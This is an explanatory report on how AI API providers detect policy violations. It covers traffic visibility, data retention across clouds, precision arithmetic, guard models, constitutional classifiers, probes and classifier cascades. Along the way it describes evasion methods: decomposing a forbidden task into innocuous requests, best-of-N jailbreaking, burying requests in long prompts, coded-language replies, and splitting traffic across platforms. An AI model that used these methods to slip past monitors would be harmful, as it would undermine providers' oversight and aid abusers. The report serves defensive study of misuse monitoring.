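# Techniques for detecting usage-policy violations in AI API traffic

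## What an API provider sees, and how detection is measured

Companies that build large AI models sell access to them through finished products, such as chatbots, and through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's own software send text to the model and get text back. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, both sell API access under a usage policy, a published list of prohibited uses. The provider is the company that runs the model and enforces the policy. The customer holds the API account, often to build its own product. The people who use that product are end users, and the provider may know very little about them.

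Enforcing such a policy is mostly a search problem. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company's classifiers (models that score text for a defined kind of violation) must process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. No staff could read that much, so providers rely on monitors, which are automated systems that read traffic and flag possible violations, and people check some of the flags. Violations are harder to find when customers run agents, which are models that work in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a command line to complete tasks with many steps, because every step of a forbidden task may look ordinary.

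### One agent run from the provider's side

Suppose a customer wants an agent to find out why a shop's website loads slowly. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the steps of such a run. The customer's software sends the model a request containing the task and a list of available tools, each with a name and a description of its inputs. The model replies with either text or a tool call, which names a tool and gives the arguments for it, such as the address of a page to fetch. The customer's software, not the model, runs the tool on the customer's machines and then sends a new request with the original messages, the model's reply and the tool's result. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call. A request and its reply form an exchange, and the linked exchanges of one run form a session, which research papers also call a trajectory or a trace.

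The API is stateless by default, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, so the customer sends the full conversation with each call. This helps a monitor because the last request of a run should contain everything before it, but that history may be inaccurate or incomplete. Anthropic lets customers write the earlier "assistant" messages themselves, and a customer's software may cut old material or restart the agent with a short note on where the work stands. Two calls from the same run may therefore share little text. Unrelated runs can also open with the same thousand words of standard instructions, so the provider has to infer which calls belong together and cannot rely on shared text alone.

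Some newer features make this easier. OpenAI offers a conversation object with a lasting identifier and a parameter that links each call to the previous response. It also stores responses for 30 days unless the customer switches storage off. Anthropic is testing message threads, in which the API holds the conversation, though a thread expires five minutes after its last request. All of these features are optional, and a customer with something to hide has no reason to use them. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* also recommends, but does not require, that customers attach a safety identifier, such as a scrambled version of a username, to each request. Without it, requests from a thousand end users can reach the provider under one account with nothing to tell the users apart.

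The provider usually can't see directly what a tool call did. Most calls go to the customer's own tools, so the provider sees a request to send an email, for example, and then whatever result the customer's software returns in the next API call. That result may be accurate or edited. If the software runs the tool and makes no further call, the provider's log ends with the request. The provider also doesn't see the code behind a tool, so one named "submit_form" could post to a test server or to a bank. The exceptions are the few tools that the provider runs on its own servers, which at Anthropic include web search, page fetching and code execution. For those, the provider has a direct record of what ran and what came back.

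### Rules that depend on facts outside the log

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* holds users responsible for whatever their agents do "through tools, browsers, or connected systems". It prohibits them from looking for or exploiting weaknesses in a computer system "without authorization of the system owner", and from coordinating malicious activity across several accounts to avoid detection. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit malicious cyber activity and circumventing the company's safeguards. They also prohibit "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". These areas include credit, housing, employment and medicine.

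Compliance with these clauses often depends on facts that the traffic does not contain. A scan for open network services produces the same log whether or not the network's owner hired the tester. Anthropic explicitly permits authorized security testing and runs a verification program through which security professionals can apply for adjusted safeguards. In effect, it uses applications to establish authorization, because the log doesn't show it. Compliance with OpenAI's rule on human review is similarly hard to verify from traffic. If a loan officer checks the agent's decision before it takes effect, the check happens in the customer's office, after the provider has sent the model's reply.

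Even a mouse click can be ambiguous in this way. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a user who has Claude click a button on a website. The click could be a test of the site's interface, or it could be part of a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks and which Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* forbids by name. No classifier can tell the two apart from one click, because the difference lies in how often the clicks come, where they land and who else is sending them.

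### Three scales of multi-step abuse

Multi-step abuse is the pursuit of a forbidden goal over many exchanges, sessions or accounts. The most compact cases fit within one session. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a simulated run in which an agent drafts a password-stealing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, collects the passwords, logs in, and emails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. All the evidence is available to a monitor that reads the whole session.

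Abuse can also spread over many sessions of one account. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, cite a threat report on people who applied for remote jobs under false identities and used language models at each stage of recruitment. Help with a cover letter or an interview question is a legitimate request on its own, but together, under an invented name, such requests amount to fraud. Brown and colleagues conclude that a defender must keep a history for each user, and note that this assumes the provider can trace all the queries to one user. Abuse spread over many accounts, the widest of the three scales, breaks that assumption.

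Decomposition, the splitting of a forbidden task into requests that each look permissible, makes all three scales possible. Pramod and colleagues define it formally. A user with a harmful intent *h* sends sub-requests *q*₁ to *q*ₖ that together are enough to accomplish *h*, though no single *q* is. As a harmless example, suppose a newspaper's AI assistant must not reveal tomorrow's crossword solution. It refuses a reader who asks for the solution. The reader then asks for a seven-letter word for a sea bird, a five-letter word for a small boat, and so on through the clues. Each is a vocabulary question that an honest reader might also ask, but together the answers fill the grid.

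An abuser can also assemble the results outside the provider's view. In the threat model of Brown and colleagues, the abuser runs a weaker model locally to split up the task and later combine the answers. The provider's model solves only the hard pieces, and neither the plan nor the finished product passes through the API.

### Recall, false positives and AUC

Most monitors produce a score, and the provider flags traffic that scores above a chosen threshold. Recall is the share of real violations that get flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless traffic that gets flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both. Precision is the share of flags that are real violations. It depends on recall, the false-positive rate, and the base rate, which is the share of all traffic that is in violation.

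Researchers often summarize a monitor's performance by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random violation above a random harmless item. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. Brown and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, on single prompts, some split from questions that safety-trained models refuse and others from questions those models answer. Its AUC was 0.60 on these prompts and 0.71 on jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to trick a model into complying.

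AUC is convenient because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but as a result it includes performance at false-positive rates that no provider could tolerate. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) provides an example. On isolated requests about hacking techniques, a probe (a small detector that reads the model's internal activity) had the highest overall AUC, but all three language-model classifiers beat it at false-positive rates below 10%, the range that matters in practice.

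### Why rare abuse swamps good monitors

Take an invented provider with 10 million sessions a day, of which 100 violate the policy. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate sounds respectable. It flags 90 of the 100 violations. It also flags 1% of the 9,999,900 harmless sessions, or about 100,000. Now pass every flagged session to a second monitor with the same two rates, and the survivors to a third:

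| | Violations among the flags | Harmless sessions among the flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one stage | 90 | about 100,000 | 0.09% |
| After two stages | 81 | about 1,000 | 7.5% |
| After three stages | 73 | about 10 | 88% |

Better recall would barely improve the first stage's precision. Catching every violation would raise it from 0.09% to 0.1%, whereas cutting the false-positive rate by 90% would raise it to 0.9%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate is also what limits software that watches computer networks for break-ins. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes the same problem with AI monitoring at the education company MagicSchool, where automated checks with a 1% false-positive rate buried the rare real failures in false alarms and overwhelmed the analysts.

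The table assumes that the stages err independently, which is probably false. The second monitor clears 99% of the harmless sessions only if the causes of the first monitor's errors don't also affect the second. If it upholds one in ten of the first monitor's false flags, 10,000 harmless sessions remain alongside the 81 violations, and precision falls from 7.5% to 0.8%. If its judgments match the first monitor's exactly, it passes all 90 violations and all 100,000 false flags, so the provider gains nothing by paying for it.

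The nearest evidence on how far real monitors share their errors comes from AI models judging other models' answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three leading models from different companies, each of which picked the better of two answers 91 to 93% of the time. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models and a cheaper kind of judge also went wrong in the same places, and running one after the other gained little. None of these judges was looking for policy violations, so the exact figures will not carry over, but the pattern probably will. Hossain and colleagues got more independent opinions from small open-weight models, whose errors correlated only weakly (0.07) with those of leading models, against 0.42 between leading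 models from different companies. The small models were a good deal less accurate, though.

### Reading a published precision figure

For a base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, the arithmetic above comes down to one formula:

precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

It is useful because papers disagree widely about *b*. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for catching agents that misbehave, reports that its best monitor has 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false-positive rate. Its precision is 60% at a base rate of 8.1%, which the paper calls realistic. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses a similar 8%, an estimate of the share of malicious queries among all queries to deployed models. That may be reasonable if malice is defined broadly, but the base rate for serious abuse by agents is presumably far lower. At the rate of one in 100,000 from the example above, the *StepShield* monitor would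 raise almost 5,900 false flags for each true one.

A false-positive rate also depends on the harmless traffic used to measure it. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) covers a related problem, agents that outsiders have taken over by planting instructions in what the agents read. One of its detectors has an AUC of 0.879 but still raises 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of runs are attacks. The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs and 39% of harmless runs chosen because they were hard to tell from attacks. A provider with many security firms as customers sees a lot of harmless traffic that resembles attacks. The false-positive rate can also turn out lower than expected. The probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, at a threshold set for 5% false positives on its validation data, flagged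 only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions.

Rates also depend on whether they count exchanges or sessions. Long agent runs give a monitor more evidence but also more chances to be wrong. A classifier that wrongly flags one exchange in a thousand would, if its errors were independent, flag about 18% of harmless sessions that run to 200 exchanges.

Recall is harder to measure than precision. A provider can estimate precision by reviewing the traffic it flagged, but nobody knows how many violations went unflagged. Published recall figures therefore come mostly from test sets in which researchers planted the violations, and they exclude kinds of abuse the researchers did not think to include.

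### When the flag comes

A correct flag counts fully toward recall even if it arrives after the stolen data has left. Time to detect measures how many steps, or how much time, an abuser gets before the first correct flag. Pramod and colleagues judge timeliness by a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to anything harmful and closes when a tool call accomplishes the goal. In the email example, a flag at message 25 is in time and a flag at message 71 is late. They also give no credit for an early flag, such as one at message 1, because a monitor that interrupts before there is any evidence of harm will interrupt a lot of honest work.

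In their tests on simulated decomposition attacks, a monitor that read the whole conversation so far had a recall of 96% at a false-positive rate of at most 10%, but its first flag fell inside the harm window in only 17% of the attacks. Nearly all the rest came early. The 17% figure slightly understates the monitor's performance, because it often flagged the user's message just before the window opened. However, the 10% limit is lenient, since a false-positive rate that high would mean a million false flags a day at the hypothetical provider above.

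A monitor can also run either in real time or after the fact. Real-time monitoring checks an exchange as it happens and can stop a reply before it is delivered. Anthropic's real-time classifiers can also trigger extra instructions that steer the model away from, for example, writing spam. But a real-time monitor must judge every exchange quickly, without seeing what comes later. After-the-fact monitoring reads stored traffic, so it can examine a finished session, compare sessions across weeks or accounts, and use more computation on the suspicious ones. Anthropic uses it to find patterns that single exchanges do not reveal. It cannot undo a reply that has already been delivered, though it can lead to a ban before the next one. It is also unavailable where a customer's contract provides for zero data retention, which means the provider keeps neither prompts nor replies.

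## Which traffic can be stored and read

A classifier that scores each reply before delivery needs no stored records, and a session monitor can work from the history in the latest request. The other detection methods rely on stored records, so a provider's retention terms largely determine which kinds of abuse it can find.

The most useful records are the prompts, standing instructions, tool definitions, tool calls, tool results and replies. Running a paid service also gives providers token counts, the time of each call, the API key that authorized it, the network address it came from and the customer's billing details. This data often reveals little about the end user, because the key and the address usually belong to the customer's server, and a reseller's proxy can hide even the customer. Providers can also store the scores that their own classifiers produce.

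Deletion deadlines and opt-outs mostly apply to content. OpenAI classes account, usage and billing data as "system data", separate from customer content, and even its strictest retention terms exclude only customer content from its monitoring logs.

### Ordinary retention and flagged content

Anthropic deletes API prompts and replies within 30 days by default, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?* Its *API and data retention* describes conversation content as "not retained by default" except with the strongest models, so 30 days is probably the maximum. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which can hold prompts, replies and classifier outputs, for up to 30 days. Google keeps prompts, context and outputs from the Gemini API for 55 days, according to its *Abuse monitoring*.

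Some API features store content as part of how they work. Anthropic keeps batch jobs for 29 days. OpenAI keeps conversation objects until someone deletes them, and lists the same retention period for abuse monitoring. A conversation object could cover months of an agent's work, but an abuser can presumably delete it.

Providers may keep flagged content much longer. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a session, the company may keep its inputs and outputs for up to two years. Anthropic's *Data retention policy* for its Slack app says the classification scores of flagged prompts can be kept for seven years, so a score may outlast its prompt. OpenAI keeps logs past 30 days, with no fixed limit, where the law requires it or where it judges this reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people.

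This arrangement works for abuse that sets off a classifier early, but much less well for multi-step abuse, because early steps that look harmless are deleted before anyone has a reason to save them. For example, someone applying for remote jobs under a false identity might generate a cover letter on day 1, which the provider's classifiers pass, and an interview answer on day 45, which they flag. The provider can then keep the answer for years, but it deleted the letter two weeks earlier.

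### What zero data retention leaves in place

OpenAI and Anthropic give only some customers zero data retention, the contract term under which the provider keeps no prompts or replies. OpenAI approves customers individually and makes them responsible for their own users' compliance. Anthropic enables it separately for each organization and excludes its consumer plans. OpenAI also offers a less strict option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps content out of the monitoring logs but still lets customers use features that store data.

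The real-time classifiers keep running under these contracts. Anthropic retains the classifier results, and its two-year rule for flagged sessions applies even to customers with zero retention. By default, OpenAI keeps no flagged text from such customers, only images that may show child sexual abuse. But it can notify a customer in writing that particular models now come under "Safety Retention" if it considers this necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep and read whatever its classifiers flag.

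OpenAI's existing checks for zero-data-retention customers evaluate each interaction individually, which the company acknowledged as the main weakness in August 2026 (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). This matters less than it may seem within a single session, because each request normally includes the conversation so far, and a monitor could read it all in memory without storing anything.

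A provider that keeps no logs cannot compare a request with earlier text if the abuser opens a new session, trims the history or changes accounts. After learning of a new attack, it can only watch for further attempts, while a provider with 30 days of logs can also look for other accounts that did the same thing last week.

### The strongest models now come with conditions

Until mid-2026, a customer's retention terms depended little on which model it used. On June 9, Anthropic made 30-day retention a condition of using Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, which it calls Covered Models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives best-of-N jailbreaking as one reason. In this attack, someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get through. Each variation may look like an odd but isolated request, so the attack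 can be recognized only from the series. Anthropic's other examples are state-sponsored espionage and data extortion. The company also requires retention for its Cyber Verification Program for security professionals, which covers some of its other models.

Many regulated businesses could not accept this, so both companies responded with designs that store the records but keep the provider's staff from accessing them. OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, keeps the content on infrastructure that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. If they find one, OpenAI receives the alert's category and severity, which it can use for enforcement, and the customer receives the full alert.

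Anthropic announced its version in September and describes it in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Automated systems analyze a rolling window of traffic, which the customer can store in its own cloud account. They look for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for stolen credentials. Flags go directly to the customer, whose staff investigate.

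Anthropic gave eligible customers ordinary zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the new system was ready, and on Amazon's cloud that exemption runs to December 31, 2026. These customers' traffic has therefore gone without stored history on some of the models where Anthropic considers it most necessary.

Google has a similar category, which so far contains one model, a version of Gemini 4 Argon with looser cyber restrictions. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* allows Google to log that model's prompts and replies for up to 30 days inside the customer's environment. Google can process them into anonymized "shingles", short overlapping runs of text that software can compare. For customers with a negotiated master agreement, Google says these logs meet zero-retention standards because no Google employee has the right to review them.

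"Zero retention" used to mean that no record existed, but for the strongest models it increasingly means that a record exists which the provider's staff cannot open.

### Models sold through cloud platforms

Many customers access a model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft rather than directly from its developer. The cloud company often runs the abuse detection, in which case the developer may see none of the traffic.

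Amazon Bedrock is the model-rental service of Amazon Web Services (AWS). When Claude Fable 5 launched there in June, customers had to let Amazon send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic for 30 days, with human review, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). With every earlier model, the data had stayed inside AWS. Amazon has since dropped the sharing. Under the current terms in AWS's *Data retention*, no content goes to model developers, and AWS itself carries out the human review that Anthropic requires. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stores all Fable traffic for up to 30 days, only classifier-flagged traffic for most OpenAI models, and nothing from Claude Opus 4.8.

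Google Cloud logs much less for its own ordinary models than for its partners' strongest ones. For ordinary Gemini models, it may store prompts for up to 90 days if a classifier finds something suspicious, and customers with a master agreement are exempt by default. For models it calls "Advanced AI", which include Claude Fable and Mythos and the main GPT models, it stores every prompt and reply for up to 30 days. Google and the models' developers run automated tools on these logs, and Google employees may read flagged prompts.

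What reaches Anthropic is less clear. Google Cloud requires customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to share the data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, but according to Anthropic's documentation, the retained data is in the cloud provider's environment. Both could be true if Anthropic's tools run on Google's machines, but neither company describes the arrangement that way.

Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on Azure and does not make prompts or replies available to OpenAI. When its software detects signs of recurring abuse, Microsoft may have a sample of the customer's traffic reviewed by AI models and then, if necessary, by authorized employees. An earlier version of the documentation stated a storage limit of 30 days. Simon (2025), a customer, pointed out in the forum post *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* that Microsoft had removed the figure. Approved customers can switch off storage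 and human review, although automated checks may still run as the traffic passes. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without them.

Anthropic itself processes the data for Claude on Microsoft's platform, for Claude Platform on AWS (which is separate from Bedrock), and for an Anthropic-managed version on Google Cloud. Knowing which cloud a customer uses is therefore not enough to tell who monitors the traffic.

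The traffic that can be stored and read therefore depends almost as much on the cloud platform as on the model. Misuse of a GPT model leaves a complete 30-day record on Google Cloud, only the flagged traffic on Bedrock, and perhaps a sample on Azure. If an abuser splits a task among the three, each company gets only a fragment, and OpenAI cannot combine the fragments because it does not receive the text from Bedrock or Azure.

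### Confidentiality against history

Customers have good reasons to object to storage. A bank or law firm may have to notify its own clients and rewrite contracts when another company starts holding its data. Some rules also restrict which individuals may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, so a provider's reviewer might not be permitted to read them, however careful the provider is. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires organizations to keep personal data no longer than its purpose needs. It does not forbid security logs, and its preamble recognizes fraud prevention as a legitimate interest, but organizations must justify how long they keep the data.

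There is little public evidence for that justification. The providers' reasoning is hard to fault. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* illustrates it with several conversations that each resemble ordinary research but may together reveal an attempted cyberattack. But neither company's announcement gives figures on how much abuse stored history has caught, or on how much more 30 days would catch than ten. The periods vary, at 30, 55 and 90 days, which suggests they were chosen by convention more than by measurement.

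How much the loss of history matters also depends on which customers have opted out. Customers with zero retention are mostly established businesses that a provider has approved, and a criminal group would struggle to get that approval openly. Misuse is more likely to come from stolen keys, rogue employees or the end users of a customer's product. Anthropic reports that some recent misuse involved stolen enterprise credentials. Sending flags to the customer works well when credentials are stolen, because the customer is the victim and knows what its staff normally do. It would be useless if the customer were the abuser.

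Customer-held storage is probably the best compromise available, but it makes it harder to link accounts that belong to different customers, because their records are kept in separate stores, often under separate keys. Both companies mention abuse that spans accounts, but neither explains in its announcement how it would compare records across customers.

If the provider's staff can't read flagged traffic, they can't check the monitor's precision themselves and have to rely on customers to report which flags were wrong. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by the OpenAI engineer Tetali, proposes confidential computing, which lets software process data that the machine's operator cannot see, and remote attestation, which proves to outsiders what software is running. It lists appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems. Under OpenAI's scheme, a customer who disputes a flag can choose to disclose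 the relevant content. This helps wrongly accused customers but gives OpenAI a skewed sample for judging its monitor.

The table below lists the records each detection method needs. Its last column assumes zero retention in the older sense, with no customer-held store.

| Method | Records it needs | Under zero data retention |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on one exchange | The request and reply during processing | Works |
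| Session monitor | The earlier exchanges of the run | Works on whatever history the latest request contains |
| Session summaries | The whole session | Lost, except for sessions the provider keeps after a flag |
| Account signals | Token counts, timing, network addresses, billing data, past scores | Mostly works |
| Linking accounts | Account data, plus stored text to compare | Works on account data only |
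| Aggregate usage analysis | Stored conversations from many accounts | Lost |
| Human review | Flagged text and its context | Possible at Anthropic; at OpenAI, by default, only for certain images |

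## Classifiers that judge one exchange

Classifiers that judge one exchange can run in real time and need no stored records. Providers build them mainly by prompting a general model, fine-tuning a guard model, training on examples generated from written rules, or attaching a probe to the model they are serving.

### Prompted models and guard models

The quickest way to build a classifier is to write the policy into the instructions of an ordinary language model, paste in the exchange, and have software read the verdict. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, did this with three of Google's Gemini models to find requests for help with cyberattacks. A provider can change such a classifier by editing the instructions, but running it is expensive. Checking every exchange with a model as capable as the one customers are using could double the provider's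 costs, and cheaper models make more mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6% of attacks buried in very long prompts, while the cheaper Flash Lite missed 55%. The researchers also tried eight other sets of instructions, but none helped much.

A guard model is a smaller language model that its developer has fine-tuned, or trained further on labelled examples, for this job. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and runs on a single graphics processor, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. In Meta's in-house test on English replies, it had 69% recall, an 11% false-positive rate and an F1 score (a kind of average of precision and recall) of 61%, according to the model card on NVIDIA's website. These figures imply that precision was about 55% and that roughly one item in six in the test set was unsafe. Real traffic contains far fewer violations,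 so precision there would be much lower. Llama Guard 4 could still serve as a filter ahead of a more accurate check, but no provider could block traffic based on its output alone.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard comes in three sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and in two variants. The generative variant reads a prompt or a finished reply and outputs a label (safe, controversial or unsafe) and a category of harm, according to *SalamahBench* (2026). For replies, it also reports whether the model refused. With the streaming variant, the prompt goes to the served model and the guard at the same time, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). If the guard passes the prompt, it scores each token of the reply as it appears.

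Checking a reply as it streams lets a provider cut off harmful output partway, but the guard must classify the reply with less evidence. *FreoStream* (2026) formalizes this constraint by giving the guard only the prompt and the first *t* tokens of the reply at token *t*. For example, a reply that begins with the effects of a poison might go on to give the antidote or the recipe.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

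*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) introduced Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. The constitution is a set of written rules about what to permit and what to restrict. For chemical weapons, the rules permit explaining high-school chemistry and restrict purifying controlled chemicals. A model without safety training generates queries that cover the rules, along with answers to them. The researchers translate and paraphrase these examples, put some of them inside known jailbreaks, and use a language model to generate more attacks. They add harmless text and fine-tune a Claude model on all of it. To cover a new threat, they rewrite the rules and repeat the process.

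The original system had two parts. An input classifier read the prompt, and an output classifier scored the reply after every token and stopped it if the score crossed a threshold. Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that defeats the safeguards on most forbidden questions in a field. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more between them. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten target questions, even at half the detail of an unguarded model.

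However, that prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot. The researchers then built a more practical version with a longer list of harmless topics and a smaller underlying model. It blocked 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, against 14% for Claude without classifiers. It added 23.7% to computing costs and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, though the refusal figure is rough because it represents only about 19 of 5,000 conversations. This version was more robust, refused less and cost less than three prompted classifiers built on the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is good evidence for training classifiers over prompting them.

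A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two gaps in the design. Attackers could scatter a forbidden question through a long, harmless-looking prompt, or have the model answer in coded language that made no sense without the prompt. Both attacks worked because the output classifier never saw the prompt. The researchers therefore replaced the input classifier with one that reads the reply together with the prompt, checking the reply in batches of tokens as the model writes it.

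Red-teamers, who are paid to attack the system, found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old design and two in 226,000 against the new one. An attack counted as high-risk if it drew out at least half the detail an unguarded model would give on more than five of eight target questions. The rate fell by about half, but a count of two is so small that much of the drop could be chance. The new design also raised computing costs by 50%.

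### Probes

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers computes thousands of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that turns these numbers into a score. In the simplest version, a linear probe, the score at token *t* is

*p*ₜ = σ(*w* · *a*ₜ + *b*)

where *a*ₜ is the list of activations at that token, *w* holds one learned weight for each activation, *b* is a learned constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.

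A guard model has to process the exchange from scratch, whereas a probe reuses activations, the numbers that the served model has already computed. The only extra work is one multiplication and one addition per activation. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this takes 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many. However, a probe works only with the model it was trained on, so each new model needs a new one. Only a company with access to the model's internals can run a probe.

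A streaming probe must score every token, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two replies begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for that paragraph towards 0.5, since half the examples containing it are labelled "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting each token's error in proportion to exp(*z*ₜ), where *z*ₜ is the score before σ is applied, averaged over 16 tokens. Tokens with a low score then barely count, so the probe is penalized little for passing a harmless opening. A confident false alarm in a harmless reply counts heavily, which is appropriate when one flag ends the reply.

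On about 7,000 exchanges from red-teaming, attacks succeeded against this probe about 1.4% of the time, nearly as low a rate as for a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. But the probe flagged more harmless science questions. Combining the two scores worked better than using either alone because the probe's mistakes differed from the classifier's more than two fine-tuned classifiers' mistakes differed from each other.

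Kramár and colleagues found that probes can fail badly on prompts unlike their training data. A common design averages the score over all tokens, so one malicious request in a prompt of 900,000 tokens barely changes the result. One probe that instead used the highest score for any token caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. The design they selected for further tests computes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest one. The table compares it with the simple averaging probe and with a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash.

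| | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary coding prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Very long coding prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Questions about security | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Long conversations about security | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
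| Conversations that turn malicious | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks disguised as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Some of these gaps are uncertain because they rest on few conversations. The false-positive figures for security conversations are all multiples of 1/61, so the test set probably held 61 conversations, and the selected probe's advantage over Flash is only five of them. The selected probe also missed a quarter of the attacks that start innocently and end with an openly malicious request, which matters most for detecting multi-step abuse. Kramár and colleagues tested only the inputs to a model, not its replies. Google has since used their findings to deploy probes on Gemini.

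### What a cascade costs

A cascade runs a cheap classifier on all traffic and a costlier one only on the exchanges that the cheap one finds suspicious. If the cheap classifier costs *c* per exchange, the costly one costs *C*, and a share *e* of traffic goes on to the costly one, the average cost per exchange is

*c* + *eC*

Cunningham and colleagues first built a two-stage cascade, in which a lighter classifier screens all traffic and sends about 10% of it to a heavier one. The lighter classifier uses a third as much compute. If running the heavier classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade takes 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43, or 57% less. The lighter classifier accounts for 77% of that total, so sending on less traffic would save little. Replacing it with a probe saves much more. The probe uses close to no compute and sent on 5.5% of traffic in production, which brings the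 total to about 0.055. This is about an eighth of 0.43, matching the saving the researchers report.

Their final system combines both scores to judge an escalated exchange, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier. The table compares the four systems, all of which check only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| System | Computing cost (old design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries | Live traffic refused |
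|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Classifier reading the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade starting with a probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the most impressive result. The improvement in security is less certain, because the last system's rate is based on a single vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts. At the previous system's rate, red-teamers would have been expected to find 1.7, so finding one is weak evidence of an improvement. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% of Sharma and colleagues, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so the like-for-like gain is fairly small. Outside the bounty program, expert red-teamers with automated tools found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of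 two classifiers.

The cascade of Kramár and colleagues applies two thresholds to a probe's score. It passes prompts with very low scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends the rest to a larger model, a prompted Gemini. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the larger model, the cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars overlap. The error was lowest when about 8% of prompts went to the larger model. Sending more increased the error, presumably because the probe was already right about the clear cases.

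A cascade can't catch violations that its low-compute first stage misses. If the probe misses 5% of violations, recall cannot exceed 95%, however good the next classifier is. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of their red-team examples and used the second classifier to filter out false alarms.

### Setting the threshold

The choice of threshold sets the balance between missed violations and false positives. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for their two classifiers and kept the pair that blocked the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit was that the false-positive rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Cunningham and colleagues aimed for a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat.

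Kramár and colleagues instead assigned a weight to each kind of error and minimized the weighted total. The weights are 50 for a false alarm on ordinary traffic, 5 for a missed attack, and 2 for a false alarm on a harmless security question. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic is therefore acceptable only if it raises recall by at least ten points. They deliberately gave security questions a low weight to tolerate some errors there, but those errors had no influence on the threshold because the data used to set it contained no harmless security questions. A security professional may well face a false-positive rate about ten times that of other programmers (6.7% versus 0.7% for the selected probe).

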